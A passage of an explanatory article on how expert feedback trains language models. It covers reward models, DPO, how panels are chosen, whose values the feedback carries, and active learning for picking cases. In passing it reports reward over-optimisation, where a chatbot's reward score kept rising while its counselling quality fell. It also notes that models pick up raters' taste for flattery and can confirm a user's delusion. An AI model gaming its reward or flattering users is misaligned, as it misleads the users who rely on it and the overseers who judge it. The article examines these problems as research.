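# Expert feedback in AI training: how fast models learn from it and whose values they take on

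## What expert feedback is and how a model learns from it

Expert feedback is the labels, ratings, comparisons, corrections and written criticism that people with specialist knowledge supply for training an AI model. Developers of chatbots and other language models (programs that produce text a word or word-fragment at a time) pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and therapists for this feedback, then retrain their models on it. The people whose feedback trains or tests a model are its panel. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a panel of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who between them wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, rated the safety of replies and compared a new model with older ones. Many panels are far smaller, which raises the questions of how quickly the feedback brings a model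 to the behaviour the experts want, and whose values that behaviour expresses when the experts are few and alike.

An expert judgement can be as small as a choice between two replies. For example, a parent tells a chatbot that their adult daughter has asked for space because she finds them too involved in her life. The parent asks whether this is fair after everything they have done as a caring parent, and whether it is best just to wait for her to come back. One reply acknowledges the parent's uncertainty and asks what "involved" means to them. The other says that the daughter, as an adult, has the right to make her own choices, and suggests giving her space while staying supportive.

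Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, showed this pair to two therapists with graduate degrees in psychology, who could pick either reply or declare a draw. The first picked the exploratory reply, reasoning that a therapist should find out why someone has come for help before offering an answer. The second picked the reply about boundaries. Knowing nothing about the family, this therapist thought it more important to tell the parent plainly that other people's limits matter, and ideally would then have asked the gentler question. Vu and colleagues used the choices only to compare finished models, but developers collect training data in much the same form.

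### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose a developer does train on the first therapist's choice. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and samples from them, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and the developer can generate several to the parent's message. The therapist then makes a preference comparison, a judgement that one of two replies to the same prompt is better. The developer adds the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply to the dataset. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred reply is only better than the other, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong.

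Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the panel's choices. It gives each reply to a prompt a numerical score, and training adjusts it until preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developer then uses these scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The updated chatbot writes new replies, the panel compares them, and the cycle repeats.

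Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe one such run at Sword Health, a digital health company, though without the last step, the return to the panel. They trained a reward model on about 30,000 preference samples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations of counselling conversations. On pairs held back for testing, it agreed with the recorded preference 78.5% of the time. They then used it to train a chatbot for 200 steps. At each step, the chatbot wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations. The reward model scored every reply, and the software subtracted the average score for that conversation's 16 replies from each score. Training made replies above their group's average more likely and replies below it less likely.

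Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because it needs judgements faster than people can make them. Two hundred steps of 512 replies require 102,400 scores, more than three times the number of samples used to train the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built the modern form of the loop to get around this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors without relevant expertise watched pairs of one- or two-second clips from video games and simulated robots and said which they preferred. They saw less than 1% of what the software did. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement nobody had managed to describe in a formula.

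In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 40 screened contractors who were not specialists. The contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers also reduced the chatbot's reward when its replies differed too much from those it gave at the start, since a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data.

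The judgements also have to be fresh, because each model has its own habits of phrasing, and comparing two replies that the current chatbot would never write teaches it little about the replies it does write. Lambert says the usual assumption is that the best comparisons come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training also kept their software from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues designed their training loop to collect new comparisons repeatedly, though most of their comparisons came from the chatbot before any reinforcement learning.

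### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, a reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of the work above uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of replies A and B. The probability that an expert prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

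If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, e⁻¹ is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. A reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every reply's score would change no prediction.

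Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each recorded comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the expert's actual choice. If the model currently scores the exploratory reply one point higher and the therapist picks that reply, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the therapist picks the other reply, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with an adjustment 2.7 times as strong. Over many therapists, these adjustments balance when 73% choose the exploratory reply, so the gap settles at one point. With Vu and colleagues' two therapists, who preferred different replies, it settles at zero.

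The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that every therapist finds the replies equally good or that half firmly prefer one and half the other, and the reward model cannot record which.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. It rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose reinforcement learning ran to its ideal end, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model. Then, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the finished chatbot would give each reply its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), apart from a factor that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Turn that round, and the reward of a reply is β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it, plus a constant.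 The constant drops out when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, π is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to a reply and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Every term is something a computer can read off the two models. The developer adjusts the chatbot until the formula fits the experts' choices, with no separate scorer and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results as good as or better than those of existing reinforcement-learning methods, with much less tuning. It left open how well a chatbot trained this way copes with prompts unlike those in its training data.

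By the same algebra, either method can turn a modest majority preference into a near-certain choice. If 73% of the panel prefer reply A to reply B, the reward gap is one point. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of A over B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a chatbot trained to the theoretical optimum would practically never write B. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves the chatbot toward it.

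Neither method depends on where the comparisons come from, and in some clinical systems they do not come from clinicians. In *ChatThero*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a chatbot that supports people recovering from addiction. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked the candidate replies used in training, and clinicians then evaluated the results.

### Why developers pay for judgement

Some work can be graded without a panel. A computer can run a program against its tests, compare a sum with the known answer, or check that every line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in models' reasoning to training on these automatic checks. A fixed rule is harder for a model to exploit than a learned score, so developers can train against it for much longer.

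No such test exists for the reply to the parent. Nobody can write a program that separates good counselling from bad, and the same is true of much of medicine, law and scientific judgement. But people can often recognise a good answer, and Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. To make a comparison, a rater only has to tell which answer is better. The developer pays for a specialist rather than a general reader because the specialist can do this when both answers sound fine.

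Having a model grade replies is cheaper than asking experts. The model can grade alone or with a rubric (a written list of criteria), though Baldo and colleagues observe that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated models' scores with those of health experts, on a scale where 1 means perfect correspondence. The median correlation was 0.69, with a range of 0.40 to 0.94. For the safety of counselling replies, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the experts', which leaves more than three quarters of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, but a developer can find that out only by asking experts, so some expert judgement remains necessary even where a model does most of the grading.

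### Where training ends up

Convergence means that a model's behaviour approaches a stable end point as training continues. A developer might track how often experts prefer the new chatbot's replies to the old one's, and consider the model converged when further rounds of feedback no longer change that figure. The reward score is a poor guide to convergence. In the Sword Health run, it kept rising while the chatbot's mark on an outside counselling test, graded from 1 to 6 by another model, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

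How fast a model converges is separate from what it converges on. Suppose one developer hires twenty therapists who all think like the first in Vu and colleagues' pair, and another hires twenty who think like the second. Both developers collect consistent data, and their chatbots might settle after about the same number of comparisons. But one chatbot would ask the parent a question and the other would talk about boundaries, a difference that no measurement of speed would reveal. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

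The two matters correspond roughly to two ways a panel's judgements can go wrong. One is random error, which averages out as judgements accumulate. A therapist might misread a reply, be tired, or choose arbitrarily between two replies of nearly equal merit. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is. Random error makes training slower and more expensive because the developer needs more comparisons to average it out, but it does not push the model in any particular direction.

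A panel has a shared bias when its members depart from the target judgement in the same way. If every therapist on a panel trained in the same school and overvalues the same technique, their comparisons all have the same slant, and the model converges on it. More data from the same people makes the result more precise without correcting the slant. Lambert lists more ordinary examples, such as a preference for long answers or flattery, that pass easily from raters into the finished model. But we can only call something a bias if we say what the target is. For a drug dose, the target is the correct dose. For the reply to the parent, it might be the view of therapists in general or of people who have been through therapy, and a panel could match one but not the other.

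Experts sometimes disagree because they hold different principles, not because of random error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari Meimandi, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, using a rubric on which they had calibrated beforehand. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes do the most harm. Their interviews and ratings suggested that each scored according to a coherent clinical philosophy, including a settled view of how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. Three psychiatrists who shared one of those philosophies would probably have agreed far more often. Their data would have looked cleaner and trained a model faster, but no one could have told from it that the other two philosophies were missing.

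## Choosing the experts and the questions they decide

The views a panel brings to training depend on how the developer picks its members. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, looking for people whose judgments matched its own researchers'. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and OpenAI compared their answers with the researchers'. Coyne (2026) recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI generally turned away anyone who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) After hiring, the researchers answered the contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

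OpenAI also asked the contractors about themselves in a voluntary, anonymous survey. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) reproduces the results in a table. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35. More than a third had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The percentages are consistent with 18 or 19 respondents, so the results leave out roughly half the panel. The table doesn't cover occupation, religion or politics.

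By Coyne's account, Anthropic chose crowdworkers for its own 2022 experiments mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not screen them for agreement, banned only a few whose work was very poor, and let the rest decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers hoped that data from a varied crowd would work as well as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. Someone with an unusual idea of harm could have stayed on Anthropic's panel but might have failed OpenAI's screening tests.

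### The market for professionals

Developers now also hire specialists, mostly through brokers. One broker, Mercor, is a $10 billion company that recently raised another $250 million. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that Mercor's recruits review AI-generated work, evaluate replies and demonstrate how they approach problems. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other brokers, and OpenAI and Meta among the companies they supply.

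In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The article also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

At these prices, a budget pays for few experts. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Even if all of that went to the experts, it would pay for about 2,900 hours at the physicists' rate, or 12 people working full time. At the lawyers' top rate, it would pay for five full-time people. More people could share the hours, but each would have to learn the instructions. The developer and supplier use the first weeks for calibration, and the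 developer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Plenty of people apply for this work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Both figures appear in Ifeng's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers. One, whom he calls Katya, had moved into content marketing before AI automated much of it. An AI interviewed her for the job, and she signed a contract and agreed to install monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two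 days after she started.

Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza spoke to said that as a project went on, the demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. One retail specialist, who wrote tasks designed to make a model fail, had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder, so some of the judgement her client was paying for came from chatbots.

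These conditions probably affect both the speed of training and the values in the data. Hurried work adds random error, and recruiting at short notice limits the panel to specialists who are free. In medicine, that might mean fewer doctors with full clinics and more who are retired or between jobs. I can't be sure how different their judgements would be, and outsiders have little chance of finding out.

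In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers mostly explained what form of feedback they collected. They said much less about how they chose and trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have influenced the data, and they rarely said which aim should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI does give the number and professions of the clinicians on its mental-health panel. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

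### What a single rating mixes together

The make-up of a panel would matter less if developers asked experts only about facts. Suppose a 68-year-old man with arthritis tells a chatbot that he is still too stiff to garden on his current dose of painkiller, and asks whether he should press his doctor for a higher one. The higher dose would let him garden again but raise his yearly chance of a serious stomach bleed from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 (these figures are made up). One reply gives the figures and advises him to stay on the lower dose. Another gives the same figures, explains that some people would accept the risk and others would not, and suggests what to ask his doctor. A physician on the panel picks the first reply.

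How much the higher dose raises the risk is a technical question with a right answer, and clinical trials can bring us closer to it. Whether gardening is worth two extra bleeds a year among every hundred such patients is a value question, and so is whether a chatbot should offer an opinion on the matter at all.

A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of question combine. Let b be the worth of a year of gardening, h the badness of a serious bleed and Δp the added risk. The higher dose is worth taking if

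$$b > \Delta p \times h$$

With an added risk of 0.02, the man should therefore want the higher dose if he thinks a bleed is less than 50 times as bad as a year without the garden. Trials can measure the added risk, but not how bad he thinks a bleed would be compared with losing that year in the garden.

Two physicians might both pick the cautious reply for different reasons. The first accepts the figures and thinks a bleed is 100 times as bad as a lost year of gardening, so the expected harm is twice the benefit. The second thinks a bleed is only 30 times as bad, but wrongly believes that the higher dose adds five bleeds per hundred patients, which makes the expected harm 1.5 times the benefit. Reading the trials would lower the second physician's estimate to 0.6 times the benefit and reverse that preference. It would not change the first physician's preference, which doesn't depend on a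 factual mistake. The training data records the same vote for both physicians without their reasons, and a reward model trained on it learns to favour caution.

Coyne's solution is to split such ratings into their parts and collect each part separately, because raters can have different jobs. They can stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every reply. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, somewhat as a legislature's does. Each job calls for different people and a different way of handling disagreement. Applied to the arthritis case, the scheme looks roughly like this:

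| What the raters do | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | Question in the arthritis case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the developer | People who judge as the developer would | Someone has misread the developer | Should the chatbot sound cheerful or neutral? |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Someone is probably wrong | How much does the higher dose add to the risk? |
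| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | How many patients would accept that risk? |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | The panel needs a fair way to settle it | Should the chatbot recommend a choice? |

Developers often don't tell raters whose standards to apply. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards, and suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement among raters is often low.

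A developer can also misrepresent what its experts decided. It might hire physicians, instruct them to prefer cautious replies, and then announce that physicians endorsed its chatbot's caution. The physicians would then seem responsible for a decision the developer made. Coyne calls this responsibility laundering.

The separation can never be complete. Calling a dose safe, for example, means deciding that the evidence is good enough, and how good it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and Barman and colleagues use it to argue that no search for truth is free of moral values. Suppose trials put the added risk between 1 and 6 in 100. If one physician tells the man 2 in 100 and another tells him 6, they may know the same trials and differ only in which mistake they would rather make.

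I think this is a good reason to ask experts narrower questions. A physician's own attitude to risk can affect the answer to "Is this dose safe?" far more than the answer to "What dose range do the trials support, and how good are the trials?"

### The case for deferring to experts

Physicians are more likely than lay raters to be right about the technical part of the question and to notice what a reply leaves out. For example, if the man also takes a blood thinner, his risk of bleeding is higher than the chatbot's figures, and a lay rater may not know to check whether the chatbot asked about blood thinners.

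A larger lay panel would not necessarily make up for this. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent voters makes a majority more reliable if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The majority of 11 independent voters is right about 75% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance, and in that case adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

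Experts can protect users from wrong answers that lay raters like. Barman and colleagues, who favour wider panels, warn that raters may prefer a short, simple answer to a scientific question over an adequate one. A lay panel might well like a reply that cheerfully tells the man the higher dose is fine. Training on those ratings would then lead the chatbot to repeat the mistake to anyone who asked something similar.

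Physicians' competence even gives them some claim to authority on the value question. A specialist in arthritis may have watched hundreds of patients make this choice and seen which of them regretted it. One basis for authority that philosophers recognise, and Coyne lists, is that following someone helps achieve worthwhile ends. This is much of the reason people listen to a good doctor. But it works best when the doctor has found out what the patient wants. A panel member reading a short message from a stranger has had no chance to ask, and may fall back on what they would want or what doctors usually recommend.

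Accountability is a weaker reason to trust experts when they judge a model's answers than when they treat patients. A physician who gives a patient reckless advice can lose their licence. On a panel, the same physician has no patient, and the people the model advises will never learn their name. The physician may not know whose model they are judging, and may have signed a contract that forbids them to discuss the work.

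Coyne points out that relying on experts can also dilute responsibility, because it gives the developer a reason not to interfere with their judgements. The developer doesn't have that excuse when raters merely stand in for it. Accountability depends most on the developer answering for the finished chatbot, whoever rated its replies.

### The case for a wider panel

Medical training does not teach anyone how to weigh the risk of bleeding against being able to garden. Coyne argues that when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, it is a mistake to treat raters' answers as evidence, because there is no fact for them to be evidence of. The developer can then impose its own preference or give a panel the authority to decide. Coyne accepts that the developer can decide matters such as tone, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds.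 For decisions with a large effect on the public, Coyne thinks a panel is more legitimate, because leaving them to the developer gives power to a handful of unelected people.

A panel has this kind of authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. A panel of physicians does not meet the first condition. The commercial projects Dzieza describes seem to fail the second as well, because the client writes the requirements and can end the work at any time.

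Another argument for widening the panel is that patients know things physicians do not. Barman and colleagues argue that knowledge is spread across people in different social positions, and that comparing their views exposes assumptions any one group would miss. During the Covid pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped reveal problems in medical experts' models of the crisis. Primatologists long explained animal hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, until more women entered the field and noticed how females behaved.

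In the arthritis case, people whose stiff hands have kept them from gardening for a year, and people who have had a stomach bleed, could draw on that experience to correct a physician's guess at b or h. But a sample representative of the whole population might include nobody who has had a serious bleed. Coyne argues that a panel needs a wide range of people more than it needs to match the population's proportions when the aim is to learn about harms.

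Barman and colleagues acknowledge that wider panels have problems too. They doubt that any panel could represent the whole world, so somebody has to choose a population and decide which differences within it matter. Feedback from ordinary users avoids that choice but probably over-represents young, educated people and those who enjoy giving feedback. Somebody also has to decide which views are too extreme to include. Barman and colleagues suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit and having a pluralistic panel write the raters' instructions, but choosing that panel's members raises the same questions.

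Even if 70% of a perfectly representative panel would refuse the higher dose, the man might still reasonably want it. A majority of strangers seems to have no better claim than a group of physicians to decide how much risk he should take with his stomach. The panel can, however, reasonably decide how a chatbot should behave when a choice belongs to the user. It might want the chatbot to give the figures, ask the man what matters to him and leave the decision to him and his doctor, with exceptions for cases such as users who are suicidal or whose choices endanger someone else. The psychiatrists who disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be were divided over much the same question.

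I think the two cases conflict less in this example than they seem to. Physicians should supply the figures and check that the reply has no dangerous omissions. Patients should help describe what the possible outcomes are like. A representative panel has the best claim to decide how far the chatbot should steer people, and the man should decide about his dose.

The developer still has to combine all this into one training signal. If one score rewards accuracy and another rewards respect for the user's choice, someone must set their weights. Coyne doesn't resolve this, saying only that choosing the weights raises the same question of whether raters should stand in for the developer, give evidence or decide.

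### When a model outperforms physicians

The competence argument assumes that experts know more than the model, which may no longer be true in some parts of medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that a system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. The Korean news story *Better Than a Doctor* (2026), by Park, reports that there were 304 cases and that physicians without textbooks or internet searches got only 22% right. It describes how several simulated doctors in the system propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests by weighing what each is likely to reveal against its cost. It also reports that the system scored 80% on cases from American emergency departments, while the physicians scored 47%.

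Training the system on the diagnoses of physicians like these wherever they disagreed with it would make it worse. The system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases, so a physician could have been right where it was wrong in at most 17 cases out of 100. Given the two scores, the system must then have been right where the physician was wrong in 64. Even with this split, the most favourable to the physicians, when only one side was right it was the system nearly four times out of five.

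Park relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, but a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. Specialists might do much better, and a developer could still learn from them. The 36% also measures only how often physicians found the diagnosis themselves, and some who missed it might still have spotted a flaw in the system's reasoning.

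For diagnosis, though, developers can often train the model on what the patient actually had instead of on experts' opinions. A biopsy or the later course of the illness may show this. Experts are then more useful for finding cases with reliable answers and for noticing where real patients differ from those in published cases. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that uses the system with real patients in emergency and hospital care.

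Experts can also teach a model about trade-offs that a correct diagnosis doesn't settle. To weigh a test's benefits against its burdens, a system needs a measure of how bad a missed diagnosis would be and how much pain or expense is worth accepting to avoid one. Physicians know a great deal about what tests put patients through, but they have less claim to decide how much greater certainty is worth to a frail patient who would rather go home.

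As models improve, more of physicians' feedback may be of this second kind. A physician who checks the chatbot's figures for the man with arthritis may soon find nothing to correct. If the developer still asks which reply is better, the answer will depend mostly on how much risk that physician thinks the man should take.

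## Choosing the cases experts label

Most conversations with a chatbot contain nothing an expert would want to change. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist who picked messages at random would have to read about 10,000, on average, to find one. At a message a minute, that would take about a month of full-time work.

When choosing cases for experts to label, developers look for inputs that are rare, that the model handles badly or with low confidence, or that ordinary labellers disagree on. In active learning, software picks the cases based on what the model has learned so far. Good choices can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, and the selection also determines which cases the experts never see.

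### Ways of finding exceptional cases

A developer can start with a detector, a program that scans messages for signs of trouble. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages that suggest psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (these rates are made up). A million messages contain about 100 real cases. The detector flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 false alarms, so a psychiatrist who reads only the flagged messages reads about 112 per real case, compared with 10,000 without the detector.

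A detector checks only for problems that someone has already described, but the model's own uncertainty can reveal other cases. A reward model is least sure which of two replies an expert will prefer when it gives them equal scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information that one more comparison adds about the gap between the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that an expert prefers the first reply. That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the uncertain comparison adds about five times as much information. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimisation, choosing pairs whose implied rewards are close together.

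But a prediction of 50% can also mean that the experts are evenly split, in which case another label changes little. A developer can tell an even split from a lack of data by training, say, five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. All five should predict about 50% where plenty of data shows an even split, but their predictions vary where data is scarce, and a new label is more useful there.

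Disagreement between human labellers is just as ambiguous. Two general raters may differ over a reply because one of them misread it, and an expert can correct the mistake. But if they differ over how much risk a chatbot should take, an expert's label only adds a third opinion.

Models that learned from the same data can also confidently give the same wrong answer, so people have to find these cases. Users report some of them, although a user whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed has little reason to complain. Others come from adversarial search, in which people try to make the model fail. Ruishan Liu, a researcher at the University of Southern California, asked 100 mental health experts to stress-test chatbots on real questions (Medzerian, 2026, *Can AI be your therapist?*). Some of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, also came from adversarial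 testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

A cheaper method is escalation, in which general labellers handle the ordinary cases and pass the hard ones to experts. In *Towards Professional Level Crowd Annotation of Expert Domain Data*, Wang and Vasconcelos let crowdworkers answer "I don't know" when a program asked them to confirm a bird's species or a dog's breed. A developer could send those cases to a specialist. Escalation works only if labellers notice what they don't know. A lay rater who doesn't know to ask about blood thinners would approve the reply to the man with arthritis instead of passing it to an expert.

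However a developer measures uncertainty, the thousand messages a model is least certain about may all be versions of one question. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes two ideas researchers have pursued: choosing the questions that rule out the most candidate rules, and using natural clusters in the data. A developer can group similar messages and have experts label a few from each group, which avoids paying for the same judgement repeatedly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten recent papers on choosing preference comparisons and describes a method that accounts for how expert each labeller is.

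### How choosing can save labels

The standard example is finding a threshold on a line. Suppose a developer can score every message from 0 to 1 by how much distress it expresses, and clinicians want the chatbot to offer a crisis hotline when the score is above some threshold. The developer wants to locate that threshold to within 0.001.

If messages are drawn evenly at random, clinicians have to label on the order of 1,000 before two neighbouring labels are likely to locate the threshold to within about 1/1,000 of the line. If the developer can choose the messages, it starts with one at 0.5. A "no" means the threshold is higher, so the next question is about 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, and after ten answers it is 1/1,024 of the line. In general, locating the threshold to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε labels if the messages are random and about log₂(1/ε) if they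 are chosen.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, stress that this calculation assumes no noise, meaning that a perfect threshold exists and every label agrees with it. Suppose the threshold is at 0.6 and a tired clinician wrongly says "yes" at 0.5. The search then looks only below 0.5. Even though every later answer is correct, it ends at 0.5, a hundred times further from the true threshold than the developer wanted.

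A more careful search keeps a probability for every position on the line and adjusts it after each answer, so that later answers can outweigh a slip. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives the approximate minimum cost when each answer is wrong with the same probability p. For a line divided into n positions, the main term is

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1 - H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

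With 1,000 positions, the search takes 10 questions if experts make no errors, 19 if 10% of their answers are wrong, 53 if 25% are wrong and 343 if 40% are wrong, plus a few more to confirm the result. Most of the saving in questions remains even when experts are careless, provided they are equally likely to err everywhere on the line.

Clinicians would agree about a message at 0.95 but disagree about messages near the threshold, where the search concentrates. Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, analyse this situation. In a simple version, a clinician's chance of siding with the majority is 50% plus the message's distance from the threshold. At a distance of 0.001, the split is 50.1 to 49.9, and detecting a difference that small takes about a million answers. The number of labels therefore grows as 1/ε² for a distance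 ε, ignoring constants. Choosing messages still takes fewer labels than random labelling, since only about one random message in 500 falls that close to the threshold, but it now takes about a million labels instead of ten.

The developer may not need such a precise answer, because a slightly misplaced threshold changes the chatbot's behaviour only on messages that divide clinicians almost evenly. In the same example, an error of about 0.03 in the threshold's position is small enough to keep the extra disagreement with clinicians below 0.001. By Ramdas and Singh's formula, reaching that accuracy takes roughly 1,000 chosen labels. A sensible developer would stop there and treat the remaining disputes as disagreement among clinicians rather than missing data.

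It also matters who labels the cases. Wang and Vasconcelos warn that crowdworkers make most of their mistakes on the hardest images, so software that selects those images collects the worst labels. Specialists would make fewer mistakes, but the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies still disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the subjects a developer is most likely to send them.

Finding the first message that needs special care can be harder than drawing the boundary. If such messages occupy a short stretch in the middle of the line, halving doesn't help until the software happens to ask about one of them. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, explain that any method limited to asking for labels then needs about 1/ε of them, as many as random labelling. Once the software has one example from inside the stretch, it can search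 for each end by halving. Experts are often good at supplying that example. For a hate-speech filter, Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest an ordinary web search, which turns up plenty of hate speech, whereas a random batch of text probably contains none.

Asking experts to describe unusual cases may be the best use of a small panel. A psychiatrist who describes three unusual ways mania shows in writing could reduce the number of labels needed by more than any formula for choosing cases. Those formulas have a mixed record on modern language models, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports experiments in which they had no reliable advantage over choosing at random.

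### Labelling the situations a model gets itself into

Conversations are harder to train for than single messages because the chatbot's replies affect what the user writes next. A chatbot trained only on transcripts of good therapists learns to continue conversations that have gone well. If one clumsy reply then annoys or frightens the user, the chatbot has to respond to a situation that the transcripts don't include.

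Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) calculate how much this matters in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a model has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step in situations the expert would reach, the expected number of extra mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the maximum is 100, or a mistake at every step.

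A simpler calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose the model has a 0.01 probability of making a mistake at each step until its first one, then gets every later step wrong. An early mistake therefore makes nearly the whole conversation wrong. On average, the model makes 37 mistakes in 100 steps, although someone who tested it on the expert's transcripts would have predicted one.

The remedy is to let the model act and have the expert label the situations it reaches. Their method, DAgger, starts with the expert's own demonstrations. The trained model then takes over while the expert records what they would have done at each point. The developer adds those labels to all the earlier ones, retrains and repeats. If the model's error rate in its own situations is ε, the bound falls to

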